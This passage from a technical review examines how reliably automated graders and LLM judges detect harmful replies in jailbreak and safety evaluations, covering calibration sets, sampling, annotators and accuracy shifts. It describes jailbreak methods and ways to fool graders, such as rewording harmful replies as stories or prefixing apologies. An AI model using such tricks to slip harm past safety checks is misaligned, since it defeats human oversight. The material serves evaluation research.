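For that, the paper relies on repeated trials. In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 graded outputs and a limit of 25%, the test kept wrong certifications near 5%. It did so again with small models classifying toxic comments and hate speech, and with replies from the chatbot Alpaca-7B to prompts from a safety dataset, SafeRLHF. The benefit over human labels alone was less consistent. The test certified good models more often when the judge was accurate, and less often when it wasn't. The condition for an advantage is

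$$J^2 > \frac{\dfrac{\alpha^2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{\theta} + \dfrac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-\theta}}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

When the true rate is close to the limit, this condition becomes the one Lee and colleagues derived for estimation. It is again hard to meet when harm is rare. With a limit of 10% and a true rate of 7.4%, the audio grader's false positive rate pushes the right-hand side above 1, so the condition cannot be met because J squared cannot exceed 1. Human labels alone would do better here. If people read 500 of the model's outputs and found 37 harmful, the standard test would certify the model's rate as below 10%.

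Much of the shortfall comes from estimating the error rates. A tester who knew them exactly could set the threshold in the 10% example at 20.0% instead of 18.6%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and suggest narrowing it by restricting the estimates to a plausible range, such as by assuming that a strong judge's sensitivity is at least 80%. The restriction helps most when there are fewer than 50 labels. But if the assumption is wrong, the test may certify unsafe models more than 5% of the time.

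Tests built on PPI usually certified good models more often than the new method did, particularly with weak judges. Feng and colleagues accept this but argue that their method shows the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, which helps testers choose a better judge. Testers can calculate both rates from the same labels whichever test they use, so this is a better reason to report them than to give up the PPI tests' extra power. A team that has labelled a random sample of the model's own outputs should generally prefer the PPI test. It should use separate data to choose the judge, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration labels makes wrong certifications more likely.

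## What a calibration set must contain

The corrections above estimate a grader's error rates from human labels, so errors in the labels also affect the corrected score. A tester can reuse a published set of labelled outputs or build a new one. Reuse takes less work, but most published sets contain replies from 2023 and 2024 models, and each set is biased by how its makers chose the outputs or defined harm.

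### The published sets

Three sets from 2024 became the usual reference points. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) collected human labels to check its own classifier. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) describes this set as 596 replies, each labelled by three annotators, and its accuracy figures imply that about 270 were labelled harmful by majority vote. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) paid five labellers to rate how much 1,361 replies would help an attacker. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardTest, a set of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs, alongside the data used to train a moderation classifier.

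The newer sets are larger or harder. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labelled 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. Mu compared graders on two much smaller sets. JailbreakQR has 400 replies, including refusals, and JailMeter-Eva is the refusal-free set of 330 mentioned earlier.

| Set | Outputs | Annotators | Label rule | Agreement | Harm categories | Models' age |
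|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation | 596 | 3, majority | Attempts the requested behaviour | – | 7 in the benchmark | 2023 |
| StrongREJECT labels | 1,361 | 5, median | Usefulness to an attacker, 1 to 5 | – | 6 | 2023 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 3, majority | Harmful reply: yes, no or unsure | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 | 13 | 2023–24 |
| JailbreakQR | 400 | 3, majority | Failed, partial or successful | Krippendorff's alpha 0.823 | – | 2023 |
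| JailMeter-Eva | 330 | – | Failed or successful | – | 6 | 2024 |
| *Coin Flip* labels | 6,642 | Paper's team and paid labellers | Compliance, 1 to 5; harmful from 3 | 95% on 90 reviewed items | HarmBench's | 2024–25 |

The agreement figures can't be compared directly. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers. Krippendorff's alpha, as used in JailbreakQR, treats confusing "failed" with "partial" as a smaller error than confusing "failed" with "successful". JailbreakQR also includes plain refusals, which people easily agree on. All six sets are in English, except that a few of the attacks behind StrongREJECT translate the request into a less common language. All six label single replies, so none helps calibrate a grader that reads long records of a model using tools.

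The 2024 sets are now mainly useful for comparing a new grader with published results. The *Coin Flip* labels have replaced them as the largest source for replies from more recent models, although the way Schwinn and colleagues selected the replies limits what a tester can measure. They also released two smaller collections, ReliableBench, which keeps the requests whose replies graders judge most consistently, and JudgeStressTest, which collects cases that graders got wrong. ReliableBench will make a grader look more accurate than it is, and JudgeStressTest will make it look less accurate, so neither gives error rates usable in a correction formula.

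### Sampling the outputs

Drawing a calibration set from the test itself, with the same model, prompts, attacks and settings, is the surest way to make it resemble the outputs the grader will face. Makers of published sets often depart from this to get enough harmful replies. Rao and colleagues added an instruction to refuse or comply to each prompt. This produced plenty of refusals and compliant replies, but a reply the model was told to give may be easier to classify than one elicited by a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues found that few of their attacks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so they added Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour.

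Almost any grader looks good on easy outputs. Wedd's preprint *The Epistemic Crisis in AI Safety Evaluation*, from the Failure-First project, tested seven graders on 20 replies, of which ten were flat refusals and ten complied in full. Six graders labelled all 20 correctly. The seventh, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, got 16 right and once justified its verdict by citing warnings that weren't in the reply. These results can't rank the six perfect graders, and they are only weak evidence that the seventh is worse. If two equally good graders disagreed on four replies, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the same grader was right on all four.

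The 20 items missed errors that appeared in the same project's ordinary grading. Two of the six graders with perfect scores on those items, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, had each labelled a clear refusal there as compliance. On less obvious replies, the two graders that agreed most often in the project's records did so only 54% of the time. At most one can be right when they disagree, so their average accuracy on those replies was at most 77%. Wedd accepts that the 20 replies are extreme cases, but the paper still claims systematic errors on unambiguous replies, and the six perfect scores do not support that claim.

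A small, easy set is still useful for checking that the software works. In one round of the project's grading, 53% of the items were technical failures that the pipeline had recorded as refusals. Running 20 replies with known answers would expose a fault of that size.

Random sampling gives a fair mix of easy and hard outputs, but it is expensive when harm is rare. If 5% of outputs are harmful, someone has to read about 1,200 to find 60 harmful ones. Stratified sampling reduces the work. The tester divides the outputs into groups (strata), labels a larger share of some groups than of others, and then weights each label by the number of outputs it stands for:

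$$w_h = \frac{N_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of outputs in group $h$, and $n_h$ is the number of those that are labelled. The tester usually groups the outputs by the grader's verdict or score.

Suppose a grader flags 1,000 of a model's 10,000 outputs as harmful, and people label 250 flagged outputs and 250 unflagged ones.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Weight | Estimated harmful | Estimated safe |
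|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 4 | 600 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 245 | 36 | 180 | 8,820 |

Without the weights, the grader's sensitivity appears to be 97% (150 of 155) and its specificity 71% (245 of 345). With them, sensitivity is 77% (600 of 780) and specificity is 96%. Judging by the unweighted figures, the grader over-flags and misses almost nothing, but it actually misses nearly a quarter of the harmful outputs. The weighted sensitivity is also very uncertain, because it depends on five missed outputs that each count for 36. Sampling error in those five alone could put it anywhere from 59% to 89%.

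Schwinn and colleagues ran the smaller of the two StrongREJECT graders over every reply and had people label only the replies it flagged, meaning those that scored above 0.5. They did this to limit costs, since one of their attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail. The design suits a study of false alarms, and people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) But nobody can use these labels to calculate the StrongREJECT grader's sensitivity, or to learn how other graders treat harmful replies that it missed. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged replies would have made both possible. HarmBench's set has a milder form of the problem, because Mazeika and colleagues balanced it using the verdicts of the classifier it was meant to check.

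Sampling by harm category ensures that a small category gets enough labels. If a test has 600 fraud prompts and 50 weapons prompts, labeling 50 outputs from each category would show whether the grader does worse on weapons. To calculate overall error rates, the tester would then give each fraud label a weight of 12 and each weapons label a weight of 1. Sampling by score lets the tester label more outputs near the threshold, where a slight change in the score reverses the verdict. If the tester instead samples at random within each true class, sensitivity and specificity need no weights, but precision and accuracy still do. Storing the weight beside each label is useful because the same weights are valid for any other grader later run on those outputs.

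### How many outputs to label

A proportion from a small sample is less certain than it looks. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the textbook formula on small samples, gives the range of true values that fit a measured proportion $\hat{p}$ from $n$ outputs. For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

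A grader that is right on 3 of 20 outputs has a true accuracy between about 5% and 36%. One that is right on 85 of 100 has a true accuracy between about 77% and 91%. The six perfect scores in the Failure-First test are consistent with any true accuracy above 84%. Only ten of the 20 replies were harmful, so the scores are also consistent with any sensitivity above 72%.

Showing that an error is rare takes many more labels. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ outputs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives roughly $n = 3/r$, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 safe outputs if the classifier grades them all correctly, and more for each error it makes.

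| Errors found | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 outputs | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A grader can meet the 0.1% standard and still fail this check. If its actual false positive rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would raise at least one false alarm on 3,000 safe outputs 78% of the time. The human labels must also be nearly perfect. If one in every thousand outputs labelled safe were actually harmful, a grader that made no mistakes would appear to raise three false alarms. When measuring error rates this low, someone has to reread every apparent error.

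These numbers apply to each group the tester wants to make a claim about. To show a sensitivity above 95% in each of WildGuardTest's 13 categories, the tester would need 59 harmful outputs per category, or 767 in total, and the classifier would have to catch every one. HarmBench has about 270 harmful replies, which is enough to support a claim about the whole set but hardly enough for one about a single category.

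The formulas also assume that the outputs are independent, but many published labels cover replies to the same few requests. The 6,642 replies in *Coin Flip* answer 100 requests, and the 1,361 in StrongREJECT answer 60. If each request has $m$ replies, and the grader's errors on replies to the same request have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is the number of replies divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, the 6,642 replies would be equivalent to about 880 independent ones. Adding requests therefore usually helps more than adding replies to existing ones.

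### Whether harm means compliance or real help

Suppose a user asks for a program that secretly records keystrokes, and the model writes one that doesn't run. Under HarmBench's rule, the reply is harmful because the model clearly tried. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to do harm from its ability. Schwinn and colleagues likewise told annotators to ignore whether the content would work. Souly and colleagues instead asked labellers to imagine being the attacker and rate how much the reply would help, from 1 (useless) to 5 (as much help as a competent model could give). The labellers had to check facts with a web search and deduct points for mistakes, so the broken program would score lower.

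A usefulness rule isn't always the stricter one. If a user asks for a fraudulent email and the model gives advice on writing one, StrongREJECT's guidelines award partial credit. HarmBench's criteria exclude replies that discuss a behaviour without carrying it out, so the same advice would probably count as safe. HarmBench also excludes vague or very short attempts.

The choice matters most in tests of jailbreaks. An earlier paper reported that an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. It printed the start of a reply to a request about explosives, and the reply seemed to comply. When Souly and colleagues ran the request again, the full replies told the user to plan, gather materials and test the result, but gave no usable detail.

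Two experiments tested the suspicion that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, which rarely refuses, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak itself. The second applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers. Replies that attempt harm and fail are therefore common in this kind of test, and these are the replies on which the two rules disagree.

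HarmBench's classifier, which is built around the compliance rule, scored replies on average only 0.013 higher than StrongREJECT's human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its typical error was much larger, at 0.24, on replies that the raters gave some credit, partly because it can only output yes or no.

Testers should choose the labelling rule based on the claim they want to make. Compliance is the right standard for a claim that safety training makes a model refuse, and usefulness is the right standard for a claim about how much damage the outputs could do. Compliance is also easier to label. Judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes an expert, and few calibration budgets can cover thousands of expert labels. Souly and colleagues made it possible for non-specialists to check the replies by using only requests that someone with internet access could answer well in an hour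 or less.

A tester with enough resources should record, for each output, both whether the model attempted the task and how much the result would help. Rao and colleagues similarly asked about refusal and harm separately. In their example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a program. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a harm label alone can't distinguish them. Their annotators also agreed more about refusal (kappa 0.72) than about harm (0.50).

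Graded labels need a cut-off before anyone can compute sensitivity. Schwinn and colleagues count level 3, partial compliance with significant caveats or gaps, as harmful. Mu also counts JailbreakQR's "partial" label as harmful. Raising the cut-off one step would turn some of a grader's correct detections into false alarms, even though the grader and the outputs stayed the same. Publishing the original grades lets readers apply their own cut-off.

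### Annotators and their disagreements

Written rules need examples. The StrongREJECT guidelines ran to more than six pages, mostly because they included sample answers. But the published version mistakenly repeats the paragraph about factual errors under the heading about not rewarding general, harmless information. If the labellers' copy had the same mistake, the heading was their only guidance on that point.

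Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers through the company Labelbox for the other 4,272. Each hired labeller first had to pass a ten-example quiz, which is short enough to let many weak labellers through. If the pass mark were eight, someone who is right 70% of the time would pass on 38% of attempts. The team then reviewed 90 of the finished assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-safe verdicts, which is consistent with a true agreement rate of roughly 88% to 98%. If harmful replies were as common in those 90 as in the whole set, there were only about 20 of them, too few to estimate reliably how often labellers missed harm.

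Annotators should see the original request without the jailbreak around it, as they did in that study. They should not see the grader's verdict or know which model wrote the reply. Lin and colleagues took this precaution with their audio models.

When two qualified people disagree on a label, one of them may have misread the reply, and a second look settles it. In other cases, the rule doesn't cover the situation. Mazeika and colleagues refined their criteria over several months as such cases came up. A tester who changes the rule has to relabel the earlier outputs under the new version. Some disagreements remain because people apply different thresholds, and a majority vote then gives a usable label but doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

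Taking the majority vote of several annotators reduces labeling errors. Suppose half the outputs are harmful and annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate. WildGuardTest's kappa of 0.50 would then mean that two annotators agree on 75% of outputs and that each is wrong about 15% of the time. A majority of three would be wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority of five about 2.5%. A perfect grader would appear 85% accurate against one annotator's labels and 94% accurate against the majority of three. Real annotators often make mistakes on the same difficult replies, so voting helps less than these figures suggest.

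Labelling errors do more damage when harm is rare. If only 5% of outputs were harmful and the majority label were wrong 6% of the time on both classes, more than half of the outputs labelled harmful would actually be safe. A perfect grader would then seem to catch fewer than half of the outputs labelled harmful. This is a worst case, since people rarely mistake a flat refusal for harm, but the tester still has good reason to have someone reread every output labelled harmful.

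Leaving out disputed outputs hides the problem. Rao and colleagues dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. They then ran GPT-4 on the rest and inspected the cases where it differed from the human label. This catches some human errors, but any that GPT-4 shares with the annotators stay in the set. The corrected labels may therefore overstate the accuracy of GPT-4 and similar graders. Also checking a random sample of the cases where GPT-4 matched the human label would show how many shared errors remain.

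With a fixed budget, paying for more annotators per output leaves less money for labelling more outputs. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research article, reports simulations of this trade-off. The simulations used real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, along with labelled tweets about jobs. One of the datasets has 350 chatbot conversations and 123 raters, and another has 4,554 items and raters from 21 countries. The simulator compared two models that truly differed and recorded how reliably the difference reached statistical significance with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item.

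Research has found that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters depended on the measure. More items helped most when the aim was to check models against the majority vote, and more raters helped most when it was to capture the full range of opinion. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

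A tester who counts a grader's errors against majority labels has the first aim, which favours more outputs, up to a point. The advice to use more than ten raters mainly suits the second aim. The simulations compared models, and labelling mistakes partly cancel in a comparison. They don't cancel when the tester needs a grader's actual false positive rate, because a thousand extra outputs with single labels would have the same 15% error rate. Three annotators per output is a reasonable minimum here, but the third is needed only when the first two disagree, because otherwise a third vote can't change the majority. If the first two agree on 75% of outputs, this saves a quarter of the labelling cost.

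The tester should keep every vote. They can then compute the corrected score twice, once counting all disputed outputs as harmful and once counting them all as safe, to see how much the disagreement matters. If the model meets its limit in only one of the two cases, more labelling won't help, and whoever owns the safety policy has to decide what counts as harmful.

### Holding labels back from grader tuning

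Like thresholds, grading prompts and classifiers need to be developed on different labels from those used to measure their accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues tuned a GPT-4 grading prompt on HarmBench's human-labelled set. They then trained their classifier on GPT-4's verdicts in 15 rounds and watched its agreement with the same human labels rise. The classifier's published agreement of 93% is therefore probably somewhat higher than it would be on fresh outputs from the same source. They kept development and testing more separate for attacks, reserving 410 of the 510 harmful behaviours for testing and supplying a second classifier so that attack developers wouldn't optimize against the one that produces the final score.

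Souly and colleagues kept tuning separate from measurement by training their smaller grader on about 15,000 replies that excluded those in the human evaluation. A tester with a few hundred labels can set aside half of them for measurement before writing the first grading prompt. The labels should be split by request, so that replies to the same request never fall in both halves. Some labels should also stay private, because a published set becomes less useful for measurement once developers can train graders on it.

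A grader can have an advantage on a test set even without seeing the labels. Mu notes that JailbreakQR came from the work that introduced the grader JADES, and JailMeter-Eva from the work that introduced JailMeter, so the people who designed each grader also shaped the definition of success used in its test. JADES scored highest on both sets, but its result on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing because other people chose those labels.

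### Keeping the set current

Labels go out of date when the policies behind them change. Mazeika and colleagues based their list of harmful behaviours on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI at the time. Souly and colleagues warn that such policies can change quickly, and give the example of OpenAI lifting its ban on military uses of its models. Storing a dated version of the rule with the labels lets later testers identify which outputs they need to judge again.

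New models are the more frequent reason to update. A practical routine is to label a random sample of each new model's outputs and compare the grader's error rates on it with the old ones. With 200 new safe outputs, 300 old ones and a specificity near 90%, this comparison would usually miss a fall in specificity of less than 5 percentage points. Having annotators relabel a few dozen old outputs with each batch also shows whether their judgments have changed, which can look like a change in the grader.

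## Why a grader's measured accuracy does not carry over to new outputs

A grader's error rates depend on both the grader and the outputs it grades. Gao ran four graders on the 596 human-labelled replies in HarmBench's validation set, which gives a baseline for comparing them on other outputs. One was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were LLM judges, which were small open models asked whether each reply complied with the harmful request.

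| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87% | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99% | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99% | 0.05 | 3% |

Gao reports the precision and sensitivity. The other columns are calculated from those figures and the roughly 270 replies that people labelled harmful. The true harmful-output rate was 45%, but a tester would have reported between 3% and 53%, depending on the grader. A grader's precision does not show how far off its rate will be. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision in the table but misses more than four-fifths of the harmful replies.

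The comparison is too narrow to show that dedicated classifiers beat LLM judges in general. It uses one dataset of replies from 2023 models, and the HarmBench classifier's developers tracked its agreement with these same labels during training. The judges are small, and Gao leaves closed frontier models to later work. Gao also compressed all four graders to four bits per weight so that they would run on a free graphics card, though the compressed classifier still matched its published verdicts on 98.7% of replies. Gao did not tune the judges' prompts and acknowledges that their wording may explain some of the harm the judges missed. Gao is the paper's only author and works at Veyon Solutions.

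### One classifier on several sets of outputs

Other researchers have run the HarmBench classifier on different outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 replies from JailbreakBench's human-labelled set, half of them harmful. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the 330 replies in JailMeter-Eva, which contains no outright refusals.

| Outputs | Tested by | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
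|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation | Gao | 90.1% | 97.4% | 84% |
| JailbreakQR | Mu | 88.3% | – | – |
| JailbreakBench sample | Eiras and colleagues | 83% | 88% | 78% |
| JailMeter-Eva | Huang and colleagues | 80.3% | 84.9% | 79% |

Accuracy falls by ten points between the first row and the last, and the classifier's precision on JailMeter-Eva is only 53%. The decline comes partly from removing the refusals, which are easy to grade, and partly from a change in the definition of harm. Huang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the reply answers the question completely, whereas the classifier learned to flag any clear attempt. Some of its false alarms on JailMeter-Eva would therefore be correct detections under HarmBench's rule.

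Changing the model inside an LLM judge can affect the judge's accuracy more than changing the outputs it grades. Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's grading procedure on JailMeter-Eva with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, and it caught 26% of the harmful replies. Mu ran the procedure on the same set with a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to refuse less, and it reached 93.0% accuracy. The published figures imply that this version caught about 89% of the harmful replies. A published accuracy for StrongREJECT is therefore of little use without the name of the underlying model.

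Results for Llama Guard, Meta's family of moderation classifiers, vary even more. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of the harmful replies in the sample used by Eiras and colleagues. On JailMeter-Eva, a keyword filter combined with a Llama Guard model caught none of the 73.

### The *Coin Flip* audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a much larger fall. Schwinn and colleagues used five types of attack to send 100 HarmBench requests to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The simplest attack repeats the unaltered request and samples many replies. Two others search automatically for text to append to the request, one of them guided by a grader's score. The fourth, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of the request. The fifth uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request.

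People labelled 6,642 of the replies, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of four graders from 2024: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge. The main comparison used 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and safe ones for every pairing of model and attack, so a grader that guesses scores 50%.

Many of the results were close to that. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B (J = −0.10) and 58% accurate for Gemma 3 27B (J = 0.16). The 20 pairings average about 137 replies each, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, and more if a grader's errors on replies to the same request tend to occur together. The low accuracy across so many pairings is therefore better evidence than any single result.

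A grader that labels every reply harmful scores 50% on balanced data, the same as random guessing, but a better threshold might fix it. To check whether a different threshold would help, Schwinn and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it a good grader of these replies.

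### What the near-chance result applies to

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that graders used in adversarial safety evaluations perform on average only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that the smaller StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful, so that grader had already misclassified every safe reply in the audit before the four others graded it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, 800 are plain refusals and 100 are safe but confusing. Graders A and B each catch 90% of the harmful replies, pass every refusal and wrongly flag half of the confusing replies. Within each of these three groups, the two graders' mistakes are independent.

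| | B on all 1,000 replies | B on the 140 that A flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 90 of 100 | 81 of 90 |
| Safe replies passed | 850 of 900 | 25 of 50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92% | 70% |

If A and B instead made the same mistakes on the confusing replies, B would pass none of the 50 safe ones, and its balanced accuracy would be at most 50%. Its specificity on the full set would still be 94%. A grader can therefore score near chance on pre-flagged replies and still have good accuracy on an ordinary test.

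The selection also leaves out any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. Those were probably harder to recognise, so the audit may overstate the four graders' sensitivity. The effect on safe replies is likely to be larger because the audit removed nearly all the easy ones. Schwinn and colleagues expected that labelling the unflagged replies would mostly confirm verdicts that were already correct.

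The paper makes some of this harder to see by calling the labelled set relatively balanced, when only 22% of the replies are harmful. It also gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the breakdown by annotator adds up to 6,642.

The result does apply to a tester who wants a second grader to check the first one's flags. On the replies that StrongREJECT flagged, the other graders added almost no information. It also matters for attacks that make many attempts, because a common rule counts a request as broken if the grader flags any one of the replies. If the grader's false positive rate is $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ independent attempts is

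$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

If a grader has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 attempts and above 99.99% after 10,000. With 10,000 attempts per request, a model that never complied would appear to fail on almost every request. In one comparison in the audit, Best-of-N had the highest raw attack success rate of any attack and the lowest after a correction for precision.

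Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags were correct and each were independent, the chance that at least one was correct would be about 70% after five flags and 91% after ten. But flags on replies to the same request are unlikely to be independent, because the replies often share whatever confused the grader. Having a person read the flagged replies would be more reliable, and there are usually few enough requests to make this practical.

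The audit also found that people did not judge replies to be more harmful as an attack's automatic search progressed. The search may still have helped, because an attack could produce a growing number of harmful replies while those that pass the StrongREJECT filter stay about equally harmful on average.

### Changes of attack, model and topic

Schwinn and colleagues distinguish three ways the outputs in a test can differ from those used to check the grader. A new attack can distort the text of replies, for example by garbling passages. A new target model may have different habits, such as adding warnings to harmful answers or discussing a topic at length while refusing. A new topic may need a different kind of judgement. They found that accuracy varied with all three and that the effects interacted. Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests were among the hardest to grade, while Gemma 3 27B's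 were easier. A tester therefore can't measure the loss of accuracy from the attack and from the model separately and add the two together.

The filter probably affects the size of these differences, since StrongREJECT may have passed a harder mix of replies for some models than for others. Evidence from a different benchmark still supports the effect of the target model. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares human verdicts with GPT-4.1-mini's on samples of replies from five models.

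| Model that wrote the replies | Grader's agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.3% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88.6% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 13.4% | 0.01 |

The grader raised no false alarms on the DeepSeek replies, so every disagreement was over a harmful reply it had missed. People therefore judged at least 87% of those replies harmful, while the grader flagged no more than about 13%. A tester who had checked GPT-4.1-mini only on its own replies would have expected nine in ten verdicts to be correct and would have seriously underestimated the harm in DeepSeek's replies. The gap may partly reflect differences in how people and the grader defined harm, but the same definitions produced close agreement on replies from two other models.

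A grader's accuracy also varies by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that LLM judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Bad financial advice can be polite and contain no alarming words, so recognizing it requires understanding why it is bad. A grader validated mostly on violent and criminal requests may have much lower sensitivity on such advice.

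Factual errors cause a related problem, since a model may respond to a dangerous request with instructions that sound right but would not work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a grader that breaks a reply into steps and checks them against outside sources. It reduced the false positive rate by 14.9 percentage points on a set of these deceptive replies. Flagging such a reply is a false positive under a rule that grades usefulness, but often not under HarmBench's compliance rule.

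A tester can also rewrite an LLM judge's prompt to set a new policy, but the verdicts may not change to match it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 general-purpose and specialised judges new contextual information and altered definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as safe. Each new version of a policy therefore needs its own check against human labels.

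One response is to include many attacks and models in the calibration set. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, did this for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). The initial calibration set has 859 human-labelled replies from 12 systems under 10 attacks. This should give a more realistic average error rate than labels from one model. But there are only about seven replies per pairing of attack and system, far too few to detect that a grader fails on a particular pairing. All 859 replies also come from only 15 requests, so the set covers few topics.

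### How style changes the verdict

The comparisons above change many things about the outputs at once, but Eiras and colleagues changed only the style. They had a language model rewrite each of their 100 replies as a bulleted list, a news item and a story, keeping the meaning the same. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels on 99% to 100% of them. Any change in a grader's error rates too large for these few disagreements to explain must therefore come from the presentation.

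| Dedicated classifier | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful replies when they read like stories. Its accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points because it also raised fewer false alarms. Bulleted lists had little effect on any of the four classifiers, slightly improving their accuracy. Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. For example, the number of harmful replies WildGuard missed rose from one to six.

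Writing style alone can change a safety score substantially. Suppose two models each produce harmful output 30% of the time, but one writes in the original style and the other writes stories. At the rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would flag 41.8% of the first model's outputs as harmful and 29.0% of the second's. The second model would seem much safer, and a correction based on labels for the first model's outputs would not remove that false difference.

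Apologies are another cue that can mislead a grader. Refusals usually begin with one, so a grader can do well on many calibration sets by treating an apology as a sign of safety, then fail on a model that apologises but still complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 LLM judges on a related task, choosing the safer of two replies. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy that had an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of 97% in the detailed results (the abstract gives up to 98%).

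That test exaggerates the practical effect, since the apology was the only difference between the two replies. In a more realistic test, the judges compared replies from different models, and adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the two replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points. One judge, Command R, penalised apologies in both tests. Longer wording with the same meaning had almost no effect in the realistic test, although people often assume that LLM judges favour longer replies.

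These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and they chose between two replies, which is a different task from labelling one. More generally, the judges that agreed most with people were not reliably the least affected by style. A calibration set in which only safe replies contain apologies can't distinguish a grader that recognises harm from one that recognises apologies. Some of these weaknesses can also be exploited. Gao found, as did Eiras and colleagues, that deliberate manipulation can make some graders pass most or all of the harmful outputs they would otherwise catch.

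### Newer and larger models as graders

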